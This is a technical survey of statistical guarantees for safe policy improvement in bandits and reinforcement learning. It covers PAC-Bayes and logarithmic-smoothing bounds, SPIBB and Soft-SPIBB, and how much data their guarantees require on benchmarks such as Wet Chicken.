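To test the bounds, Sakhi and colleagues turned four labelling datasets into bandit problems. The context is an image or video, the action is a guessed label, and the reward is 1 if the guess is correct. The data include the reward only for the label that the behaviour policy guessed.

| Dataset | Logged records | Actions | Parameters in the learned policy's mean |
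|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 57,000 | 10 | 7,840 |
| EMNIST-b | 107,160 | 47 | 36,848 |
| NUS-WIDE-128 | 153,700 | 81 | 10,368 |
| Mediamill | 29,444 | 101 | 12,120 |

They trained a behaviour policy on a separate 5% of each training set, which kept the prior independent of the logged records. They then varied its sharpness, from nearly uniform guessing to strongly favouring its most probable label. The learned policies draw the weights of a linear scoring function from a Gaussian distribution and pick the label with the highest score. If the Gaussian's variance is fixed, the KL penalty is half the squared distance between the new mean weights and the behaviour policy's. All runs used δ = 0.05 and a floor of one over the number of actions.

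The older bound certified no improvement in any scenario, and on some datasets it was vacuous. It did no better with mixed logit policies, the class London and Sandler had used, which draw random weights and then choose a label with probabilities that depend on the scores. The two newer bounds certified improvements in most scenarios. The Catoni-type bound did well when the behaviour policy was close to uniform, but sometimes failed on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the policy was sharp. This fits the formulas, because a sharp policy makes most of the relevant weights small, but the Catoni-type bound still includes a penalty for the largest possible weight.

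The variance-sensitive bound with c = 1/2 certified an improvement in every scenario. Its results were weakest when the behaviour policy was nearly uniform, and in that case the Catoni-type bound gave a better guarantee on NUS-WIDE-128. Tighter bounds also led to policies with higher true returns. In a separate test on FashionMNIST and Mediamill, recording up to eight guesses per context improved both the guarantees and the policies.

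These conditions are favourable because the analyst knows π_β exactly and has tens of thousands of independent records. The policies are also linear, but that restriction may matter less. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) reports non-vacuous guarantees for randomised neural networks, especially when the prior used some of the data. However, a non-vacuous guarantee can still be lower than the behaviour policy's return.

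### Self-normalised weights and logarithmic smoothing

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, limit the effect of large weights without clipping. They divide the sum of weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose that by chance 120 of the clinic's 1,000 patients received the new drug and 84 did well. The ordinary estimate is (84 × 10)/1,000 = 0.84, while the self-normalised estimate is (84 × 10)/(120 × 10) = 0.70. The self-normalised estimate always stays between 0 and 1, but it has some bias.

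Their lower bound shrinks the estimate by a factor that reflects this bias and subtracts a term for how much the estimate would change if individual weights were redrawn. Both can be simulated from the recorded contexts and the known π_β. The proof assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. On a synthetic problem with 5,000 records, using this bound to choose among three candidate policies always selected the best one, while a simpler bound for the same estimate was vacuous. In a separate test of tightness with 10,000 records, the bound stayed below the policy's true return in all 100 repetitions. For failure probabilities of 10% or less, it was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds. The paper reports no certified margin over the behaviour policy.

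Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, found a tighter bound with a shorter proof. Let X be a weighted reward, with mean J(π). The ratio (1 + λX)/(1 + λJ(π)) has mean exactly 1, and so does the product of these ratios over n independent records. The product therefore exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + λJ) ≤ λJ, gives

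J(π) ≥ average of (1/λ) ln(1 + λX) − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

The logarithm acts as a soft cap on weighted rewards. At λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 10 counts as 9.5, one of 100 as 69, and one of 1,000 as 240. The bound includes neither the largest possible weight nor a variance. For the clinic's policy of always giving the new drug, with 1,000 patients, λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.51, compared with 0.31 from Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same weighted rewards.

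The paper smooths 1/π_β instead of the whole weight and adds KL(Q‖P) to ln(1/δ), so that the bound holds for all policies at once. This bound is tighter than earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for clipped weights. The proof requires non-negative rewards, so it does not cover doubly robust estimates.

Sakhi and colleagues compared bounds for a fixed policy by measuring the gap between each bound and the policy's true return, as a fraction of that return. One competing method, implicit exploration, adds a small constant to π_β in the denominator.

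| Records | Self-normalised | Clipped, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Each method also chose among four policies, including the behaviour policy, in 110 runs. Ordinary weighted estimates chose a policy worse than the behaviour policy in 11 runs and self-normalised estimates did so in 10, while none of the lower bounds ever did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy in 86 runs, compared with 10 for the clipped bound and none for the self-normalised bound.

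The learning experiments covered 200 scenarios, with behaviour policies of varying sharpness and four datasets, three of which were also used in the 2023 experiments. On average, the bound certified an improvement of 26.3% of the distance between the behaviour policy's return and a perfect score of 1, and the learned policies actually covered 36.8% of that distance. From a starting return of 0.5, for example, these shares would mean a guaranteed return of 0.63 and a true return of 0.68. Policies learned with implicit exploration were about as good, so smoothing mostly improved the certificate.

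*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies and addresses two limits of this result. The bound covers a single batch, so it does not allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives. Its analysis also contains a variance-like term that stays positive even if the behaviour policy is already optimal. The paper changes both the objective and the estimate to obtain a sequential algorithm that converges faster.

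### Gaps in coverage and aversion to risk

Importance weighting has nothing to work with where the behaviour policy never takes the candidate's action. An earlier method that maximises lower bounds assigns such candidates a bound of minus infinity, even if the gap affects only a few contexts. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, keep the bound finite by estimating the whole distribution of rewards. For each uncovered context they assume the worst outcome, and they add the share of such contexts, u, to the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated cumulative probabilities of all policies in the class are then off by at most

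(σ + 2) √( (8/n)( ln(20/δ) + d ln(nK²) ) ) + u.

Here K is the number of actions, d measures the complexity of the policy class, and σ is the root mean square of 1/π_β for the candidate's actions, counting uncovered contexts as zero. If 10% of patients belong to types for which the doctors never tried the proposed drug, the error can't fall below 0.1.

A bound on the distribution also covers criteria other than the mean, such as the average outcome in a chosen tail. Wan and colleagues show that the loss relative to the best policy in the class shrinks as 1/√n when the data cover that policy, the same rate as for the mean. But the guarantee for a tail average can be much wider. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the mean is at most the error in the distribution, while the guarantee for the average over a 1% tail is 100 times as wide. With two actions chosen by coin toss, 10,000 records,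 d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.46 for the mean and a vacuous 46 for the tail average.

The paper's main text has no experiments, and its comparator is the best policy in the class. Since the lower bounds hold for every candidate, a user could still compare the chosen policy's bound with the behaviour policy's performance on the same criterion, and deploy the chosen policy only if its bound is higher.

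## Copying the behaviour policy where data are thin: the SPIBB guarantee

If there are few states, an algorithm can estimate the effect of each action in each state from all the records of that state-action pair, without importance weights. The possible error in each estimate then depends on the number of records for that pair.

### A guarantee limited by the rarest pair

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from the empirical model and an error bound e(s, a) for each state-action pair. The bound limits the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between the estimated and true probabilities of the next state. This distance is at most 2. If the model gives a patient a 60% chance of being stable next month and the true chance is 50%, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

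Every model within these limits is plausible. Ideally, the learner would choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over π_β, as described in the first section, but Petrik and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A test that needs less computation accepts a policy if its worst-case return exceeds the behaviour policy's best-case return, but this can reject even the optimal policy. In one of their examples, the optimal and behaviour policies both pass through the same uncertain state, worth either −10 or +10. The optimal policy earns 1 more in either case, but the test rejects it because its worst-case return, −9, is below the behaviour policy's best-case return, +10.

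The simplest option is to take the policy with the highest return in the empirical model. Let V_max be an upper limit on the size of any return. Petrik and colleagues show that this policy falls short of the best possible policy, and therefore of π_β, by at most

(2γV_max / (1 − γ)) × (the largest e(s, a) over all pairs).

A state-action pair that never occurs in the data has an error bound of 2, however many records the other pairs have. Laroche and colleagues report that the largest error bound would have been 2 in all their experiments. In their gridworld, where γ = 0.95 and returns lie between 0 and 1, the permitted loss would then be 76.

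### The copying rule

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), removes the requirement that every state-action pair be well sampled. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the behaviour policy, not resampling. The user sets a threshold, N∧. If a pair has fewer than N∧ records, the learned policy must take that action in that state with exactly the probability that π_β gives it. SPIBB then finds the policy with the highest return in the empirical model among those that obey this rule.

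SPIBB finds its policy by policy iteration, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the expected return of each action in the empirical model, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions. The second updates the policy in each state. Actions that are rare in the data for that state keep their probabilities under the behaviour policy, and the remaining probability goes to whichever other action has the highest expected return. Laroche and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy in the empirical model that the rule allows.

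Suppose the clinic's doctors sometimes give a patient both drugs together, and the dataset contains 200 visits by patients in relapse. The last three columns show the policy after one update, starting from the doctors' habits.

| Action | Behaviour policy | Records | Estimated return | N∧ = 10 | N∧ = 50 | N∧ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 60% | 120 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| New drug | 30% | 60 | 6 | 0% | 90% | 30% |
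| Both drugs | 10% | 20 | 8 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

With N∧ = 50, only the combination is rare, so it stays at 10%. The other 90% goes to the new drug, which raises the state's estimated return from 5.6 to 6.2. With N∧ = 10, every patient gets the combination, based on 20 records. With N∧ = 100, only the standard drug is well sampled, so it keeps its 60% and the policy does not change.

Laroche and colleagues also test a relaxed variant, which may take a rare action less often than π_β does, but never more often. If the combination's estimated return were 2 instead of 8, SPIBB with N∧ = 50 would still prescribe it at 10% of visits, while the relaxed variant would drop it and give everyone the new drug.

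### The theorem and its proof

For SPIBB's policy π̂, the inequality J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_β) ).

The first term bounds the sampling errors of the two policies, and the bracketed term is the gain of π̂ over π_β in the empirical model. This gain is never negative, because π_β satisfies the copying rule and π̂ is the best policy in that model that does.

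The proof begins with a single pair that has N records. The L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the estimate exceeds the true probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−Nε²/2). There are 2^|S| sets of states, so by the union bound

P(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ 2^|S| exp(−Nε²/2).

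This is Weissman's inequality, and it is where the factor 2^|S| comes from. A second union bound, over states and actions, multiplies the right-hand side by |S||A|. The additional factor of 2 leaves room for errors in the estimated rewards, which Petrik and colleagues treat as known. Setting the total equal to δ, with N = N∧, gives

ε = √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ).

This error accumulates over the horizon. At each decision, an error of ε in the next-state probabilities changes the expected future return by at most εV_max, and the error in the reward adds at most another εV_max. Summing over all future decisions, with discounting, gives a sampling error of at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of 2 is unnecessary but have not proved it. Counting the sampling error once for π̂ and once for π_β gives the 4 in the theorem.

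So far the argument requires accurate estimates for every pair, which the data do not provide. The proof therefore treats a well-sampled action and any rare actions that follow it as one longer action, which ends when π̂ is next free to differ from π_β. During the longer action, π̂ and π_β behave identically. In the clinic, the records of patients who received the new drug already include what happened when doctors occasionally followed it with the combination. Each longer action starts with a well-sampled pair, so the data contain at least N∧ examples of it. This step works only if π_β collected the data.

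The resulting error bound covers all policies that obey the copying rule, so SPIBB needs no held-out test set.

### What drives the error term

The logarithm contains the factor 2^|S|. With 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 43.6, of which 2^|S| contributes 34.7. The N∧ needed for a given error therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

The exponent |S| is there because any action might lead to any state. The proof in *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this exponent by splitting each transition into a chain of two-way branches (the patient moves either to the first state or elsewhere, and if elsewhere, either to the second state or to a later one). The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which is 15.7 in the same example, so the required N∧ falls by nearly two thirds with no change to the algorithm.

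The error term is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) and to V_max, the largest possible return, which may also grow with the horizon. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the error term by 10 if V_max stays fixed, and by 100 if V_max also scales with 1/(1 − γ). This growth is much slower than the exponential growth of trajectory weights with the horizon.

### N∧ as sample size and conservatism constant

In SPIBB, the user chooses N∧, whereas the dataset determines the smallest count in Petrik and colleagues' guarantee. The choice of N∧ affects both parts of ζ. Raising it from 25 to 100 halves the error term, but the policy can then change the probabilities only of actions with at least 100 records, so the gain in the empirical model shrinks or stays the same.

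The total size of the dataset does not appear in the theorem. With more data, more state-action pairs reach the threshold N∧, which gives SPIBB more freedom to improve the policy, but the error term does not shrink unless the user also raises N∧.

For a given error term, N∧ must be four times the count that Petrik and colleagues' guarantee requires, but only pairs where the policy departs from π_β need that many records. Even so, in the monthly clinic with two states, two drugs, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, an error term of 1 on a scale that ends at 10 requires about 2.1 million records for each such pair.

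Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, describe SPIBB as one of the most commonly used safe policy improvement methods, but note that users set thresholds by hand instead of using the theoretical sample sizes. Their version pools the counts of state-action pairs known to share the same unknown probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on each square of an icy grid. As a result, fewer pairs fall below the threshold N∧, and the guarantee is unchanged.

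### Gridworld and random problems

Laroche and colleagues also set N∧ by hand, so their experiments test the copying rule more than the theorem. In the first experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a reward of 1 in the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The behaviour policy has a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times for datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, each time drawing a new dataset, training a policy with every method and computing its true return. They report the mean and the 1%-CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 1,000 runs.

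| Method | Mean return | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the empirical model, no constraint | Above π_β, but far from optimal | Very poor, at times even with large datasets |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Cautious with little data, slightly better than the unconstrained method with more | Nearly safe |
| Best worst-case return (robust) | Below the unconstrained method | Too low to appear on the chart |
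| Penalty on rarely seen actions | Among the best | Below π_β with small datasets |
| SPIBB | Just behind the best | Safe, except with a low N∧ and 10 trajectories |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Among the best | Above π_β throughout |

The unconstrained method fails because the behaviour policy takes some actions very rarely. Even a large dataset may contain only one or two records of such an action, and a lucky outcome can make the action look excellent. The robust method is too cautious and stays in the middle of the grid, where data are plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the optimal return on large datasets.

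None of the competing methods had a meaningful guarantee as run, either. The safety tests for the robust and penalty methods failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues left the tests out. They ran high-confidence policy improvement with the approximate t-test, and its best setting allowed a failure probability of 90%. The penalty method subtracts κ/√N from the reward of a state-action pair that appears N times in the data. In theory κ should be about 100, but 0.003 worked best. At 0.002 the method behaved much like the unconstrained method, and at 0.004 its policy avoided the goal.

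The second experiment used randomly generated problems with 50 states (25 according to the paper's appendix) and four actions, each of which could lead to four different states. Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the behaviour policy. When it was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, almost any change was an improvement. The unconstrained and penalty methods did best on both measures, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the behaviour policy was nine tenths of the way to optimal, only the two SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs, by a standard that tolerates small losses.

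Laroche and colleagues say the theorem predicts such losses, since it guarantees only approximate improvement. But with N∧ = 10 and 50 states, the error term is over 200 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem would be consistent with any result. The experiments support the copying rule as a practical safeguard and suggest that the proof greatly overstates the sampling error in these problems.

### Why the relaxed variant was safer

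The relaxed variant has no guarantee, because the proof requires π̂ and π_β to give rare actions the same probabilities. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) therefore class it as a heuristic in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. Yet in most of the tests it was both safer than SPIBB and better on average.

A further gridworld experiment suggests why. Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy but had SPIBB copy the original π_β, which breaks the theorem's assumption that π_β collected the data. Both SPIBB methods still beat their competitors, though they were not fully safe with N∧ of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. This time the strict version did slightly better than the relaxed one. They explain that a reasonable behaviour policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, and the relaxed version benefits from this bias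 in the data. Its extra safety therefore depends on a behaviour policy that is already fairly good.

### When the behaviour policy is unknown

SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities so that it can copy them. If they are unknown, Simão and colleagues estimate them from the action frequencies in the dataset, and use equal probabilities in states that don't appear there. Using these estimates adds the estimation term from the first section to SPIBB's ζ.

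SPIBB's error term depends only logarithmically on the number of actions, while the estimation term grows with the square root of that number. The square root arises because the proof applies its argument about sets of next states to sets of state-action pairs as well, and there are 2^(|S||A|) of those. Extra steps within the same few trajectories do not reduce the estimation term, because later steps in a trajectory depend on earlier ones.

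In 250,000 random problems with a good behaviour policy, SPIBB had a slightly higher mean return with an estimate of π_β than with the true π_β. In the worst runs, the two differed on small datasets, where the 1st-percentile return with the estimate was close to that of simply imitating the data. With around 100 trajectories, it was close to that of SPIBB with the true π_β.

The drop in return was larger in the helicopter task, where a neural network imitates π_β. The mean return of π_β itself was 2.27. A similarity score replaces the counts in this task, so the theorem does not apply.

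| Method | Mean return, 3,000 transitions | Runs better than π_β | Mean return, 10,000 transitions | Runs better than π_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true π_β | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, imitated π_β | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Penalty on rarely seen actions | 0.37 | 0.6% | 3.16 | 87.6% |
| Unconstrained deep Q-learning | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB lost almost all of its average improvement when π_β was unknown. With 10,000, SPIBB with the imitated policy had a lower mean return than the penalty method but was much more reliable, with a 1st-percentile return of 2.15 against the penalty method's 0.23. Soft-SPIBB, which limits policy changes on uncertain actions instead of forbidding them, did better still. However, Scholl and colleagues later showed that its safety proof relies on an assumption that does not hold in general.

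## Count-based guarantees tested on a small benchmark

Scholl and colleagues found the flaw in Soft-SPIBB's safety proof and repaired the algorithm. They then measured how much data count-based methods need before the guarantees become useful. Their main test problem, Wet Chicken, is small enough that they could compute any policy's return exactly.

In Wet Chicken, a boat floats on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states. The reward at each step is the boat's distance from the start (0 to 4), so rewards are highest near the waterfall. A boat that goes over the waterfall returns to the start. The current is stronger on one side of the river and the turbulence is stronger on the other. The five actions are drifting, paddling back at half or full strength, and moving left or right. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80.

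The behaviour policy heads for the middle of the river and paddles back once there, but 10% of the time it picks an action at random. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a policy that always acts at random and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

### The threshold SPIBB needs

Suppose a user will accept a loss of 8, which is most of the behaviour policy's advantage over random actions. Setting the error term in SPIBB's theorem equal to ζ and solving for N∧, the number of records below which SPIBB copies the behaviour policy, gives

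N∧ = ( 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ).

This leaves out the gain in the empirical model, which is known only after training. Scholl and colleagues centre the returns around zero, so V_max is about 20. With ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.8, so SPIBB needs about 2.07 million records of a state-action pair before it may change the policy there. The behaviour policy takes each action it does not prefer 2% of the time, so collecting that many records of one such action would take about 100 million visits to a single state.

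Scholl and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 1,832,114. That is the result for δ = 0.95, so they probably entered the confidence level instead of the failure probability. Their printed formula also omits the square on V_max, although their number includes it. Neither slip changes their conclusion that SPIBB would return the behaviour policy on any realistic dataset.

Tuning N∧ for performance on the same benchmark gave a best value of 7, about 300,000 times smaller. At N∧ = 7, the error term is about 4,350, on a scale with a maximum of 80. *Deep SPI* (2025), which develops a different approach for large state spaces, calls the required number of records "gigantic".

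### Soft-SPIBB and the flaw in its proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. One extra record can turn an action that the algorithm must copy into one that it may choose every time. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) |π̂(a|s) − π_β(a|s)| ≤ ε,

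where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The conservatism constant is ε, and smaller values are more cautious.

In the earlier clinic example, patients in relapse had 120 records of the standard drug, 60 of the new drug and 20 of the combination, with estimated returns of 5, 6 and 8. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives error bounds of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.74. With a budget of ε = 0.2, the combination can then rise from 10% to 29% of prescriptions, while the standard drug falls from 60% to 41%. SPIBB with N∧ = 50 could not raise the combination above 10%. The faster of two algorithms by Nadjahi and colleagues finds such changes step by step, moving probability from the action with the lowest estimated return to the action with the largest gain per unit of error.

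The safety proof must limit how errors build up over many steps. It assumes that, for every state-action pair, the average error bound of the next pair is at most κ times its own, for some κ below 1/γ. Discounting then shrinks the errors faster than they grow.

Scholl and colleagues refute this assumption with a simple environment. From the starting state, the only action leads to one of n final states, each with probability 1/n. If the dataset contains N visits to the start, each final state has about N/n records, so its error bound is about √n times that of the start. An uneven split only raises the average bound across final states. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ. For any discount factor γ above 0.71, two final states are enough. If 100 records split evenly between them, the error bound grows by a factor of 1.41, while at γ = 0.9 the assumption allows a factor of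 less than 1.11.

For any discount factor between 0 and 1, the assumption fails for some n, whatever the behaviour policy and however large the dataset. The problem also arises in less contrived cases, because the records are spread thinly wherever one action leads to many states. Scholl and colleagues found no behaviour policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption at any discount factor above 0.6 in randomly generated problems like those Nadjahi and colleagues had used. By then Simão and colleagues had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

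Even where the assumption holds, the bound is very loose because it contains the term (1 + γ)εV_max / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)), which is 15,600 εV_max at γ = 0.95 and κ = 1.

### The repaired algorithm

Nadjahi and colleagues' second theorem does not need this assumption, but it requires the new policy to be advantageous. This means that in every state, the new policy's actions must be at least as good on average as those of π_β if π_β makes all later decisions. Their algorithms meet this condition only if they stop after one round of policy iteration.

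Scholl and colleagues add the condition as a constraint and call the resulting algorithm Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. They also change how the algorithm checks the condition. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π_β. They estimate Q(s, a) by Q̂(s, a), the average return recorded after that pair. They use this average because Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent observations, and they saw no way to apply it to a value computed from the empirical model.

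The proof starts from an exact identity, in which d(s) is the discounted number of visits that π̂ makes to state s:

J(π̂) − J(π_β) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) (π̂(a|s) − π_β(a|s)).

Now write Q as Q̂ + (Q − Q̂). The part with Q̂ cannot be negative, because the new constraint forbids it. Let G_max be the largest absolute value of any return. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between Q and Q̂ is at most e(s, a)G_max for every pair, so the error budget limits the second part to εG_max per visit. The discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

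ζ = εG_max / (1 − γ).

The error bound e(s, a) contains ln(2|S||A|/δ), without SPIBB's factor 2^|S|, because the proof requires return estimates for only one policy, π_β, whereas SPIBB's proof covers every policy that obeys the copying rule. The tradeoff is that the algorithm can rarely choose actions that improve returns only if later decisions also change.

The guarantee also assumes that the recorded returns for each pair are independent. In one long trajectory, as in Wet Chicken, returns from nearby visits share most of their rewards, so they are at best approximately independent.

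In the clinic, with γ = 0.9 and returns centred so that G_max = 5, the budget of 0.2 permits a loss of 10, which is the full range of returns. Limiting the loss to 1 requires a budget of ε = 0.02, and the combination then rises only from 10% to 12%.

### Certified and measured returns

The tests also included DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), which Schneegass, Hans and Udluft proposed in 2010. DUIPI estimates the variance of each action's value along with the value itself, carrying the uncertainty in the transition and reward estimates backwards through every step. It then chooses actions by

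estimated value − ξ × standard deviation.

If the values are normally distributed, setting the conservatism constant ξ to 2.33 gives a lower bound that holds with 99% probability. Scholl and colleagues modified DUIPI to avoid actions that never appear in the data, which improved it considerably.

They first tuned every method for performance alone and ran each one 10,000 times. Methods that penalise uncertain values had the best mean returns, while methods that restrict the policy generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. The best of the restricting methods was a heuristic version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The repaired algorithm did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB, and both beat SPIBB. But the repaired algorithm's tuned settings in Wet Chicken were ε = 1 and δ = 1, so its guarantee allowed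 a loss of 800 and had zero confidence.

In a second experiment they chose settings that made the bounds meaningful at a confidence of at least 99%. The behaviour policy now acted at random 20% of the time and had a return of 29.5. They set ε = 0.01 for the repaired algorithm, which permits a loss of up to 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8 and so certifies a return of at least 21.5. They tested it with error bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance of the recorded returns. They left out SPIBB because of the N∧ it would have needed.

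| Steps in the dataset | Repaired, Hoeffding: 1%-CVaR | Repaired, Bernstein: 1%-CVaR | Certified return, both versions | DUIPI: 1%-CVaR | DUIPI: certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
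| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired algorithm's certificate depends on ε and not on the size of the dataset, so it stays at 21.5, barely above the return of random actions. More data only lets the algorithm change the policy more. With 10,000 records of each of two actions, the budget lets it move about 11 percentage points of probability from one to the other. It needs about 810,000 records of each to switch completely.

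Halving ε to 0.005 raised the certified return to 25.5 but lowered the results for a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2. Cutting δ to 0.001 lowered them much less, to 31.9 and 34.9. This fits the formulas, in which the permitted loss is proportional to ε while δ appears only inside a logarithm.

DUIPI's certificate is much closer to its results, and it certifies a large improvement over the behaviour policy once the dataset has 500,000 steps, an average of 4,000 records per state-action pair. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI returned the behaviour policy without its random actions.

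However, DUIPI's guarantee is only approximate. Its variance calculation uses a linear approximation of the value function and ignores correlations between state-action pairs, and its confidence level assumes normally distributed values. All the bounds in the table held in every run, so these approximations did no visible harm here. But Scholl and colleagues report that DUIPI had difficulty estimating the variance in Wet Chicken during the first experiment, and the method doesn't warn users when this happens.

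### Lowering the number of records

Wienhöft and colleagues split each transition into two-way branches in their proof, which lowers the N∧ for a loss of 8 in Wet Chicken from 2.07 million to 1.18 million. They also derive a second bound, which gives about 870,000. With only two outcomes, the uncertainty about a probability follows a beta distribution, so they calculate the width of the interval directly instead of using a general inequality. The calculation starts from a uniform prior over the unknown probability, so its δ refers partly to that prior and not only to the random draw of the dataset.

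The new bounds' advantage over SPIBB's grows with the number of states. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, SPIBB's formula requires about 100 million records per pair, and the two new bounds require about 21 million and 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible. In very small problems where 2^|S| is below 4|S||A|, such as the monthly clinic, the first new bound is worse than SPIBB's.

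One step in the proof also looks incomplete. Only the first branch of each chain is guaranteed to have N∧ records. The proof treats later branches as SPIBB's argument treats rare actions, by joining them to the preceding action. But the joined action can again lead to many states, while the proof uses the error bound for an action that leads to only two.

Wienhöft and colleagues could not use the theoretical thresholds in experiments, so they chose N∧ by hand. They then computed the loss that SPIBB's theorem would permit and found the smaller N∧ that permits the same loss under their own bounds. They repeated each test 1,000 times on three benchmarks, including Wet Chicken. In the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data as SPIBB. This shows that a lower threshold helps, but a user who sets N∧ by hand could have lowered it without the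 new bounds.

Engelen and colleagues pool records across related state-action pairs in their version of SPIBB, and also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. Each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some benchmarks. Pooling made the worst runs worse in some cases, because one bad estimate affects many states. The losses stayed within the permitted amount, but that amount was 2,895 in a taxi problem with N∧ = 200.

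Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change the policy only at "decision points". These are states where some action has at least N∧ records and an estimated return no lower than the behaviour policy's average there. In all other states the algorithm defers to the behaviour policy. In a clinic, it would tell the doctors to carry on as usual, so nobody needs to know their prescribing probabilities. The permitted loss is

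ζ = (V_max / (1 − γ)) √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. As in the repaired Soft-SPIBB, the proof only estimates returns under π_β, which avoids the factor 2^|S|. To keep these returns independent, it uses at most one visit per trajectory, so N∧ effectively counts trajectories.

The table compares the requirements for a permitted loss of 8 in Wet Chicken at δ = 0.05. The last row uses the full range of returns, V_max = 80, and assumes that all 125 pairs reach the threshold.

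| Bound | Records needed per changed pair |
|---|---|
| SPIBB | 2,070,000 |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, two-way branches | 1,180,000 |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta distribution | 870,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 313,000, each from a different trajectory |

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid, with data from an expert who was optimal except in a few states, where they usually chose the worst action. Over 500 datasets, the method had higher returns than its competitors in the worst runs and a similar mean return. It also beat SPIBB when SPIBB had to estimate the behaviour policy. But they used N∧ = 20, which makes the bound vacuous for any γ above 0.61, even with a single decision point. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred to the doctors in more than 95% of states. It was the only method whose estimated return exceeded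 the doctors', though this estimate came from past records, not from treating patients.

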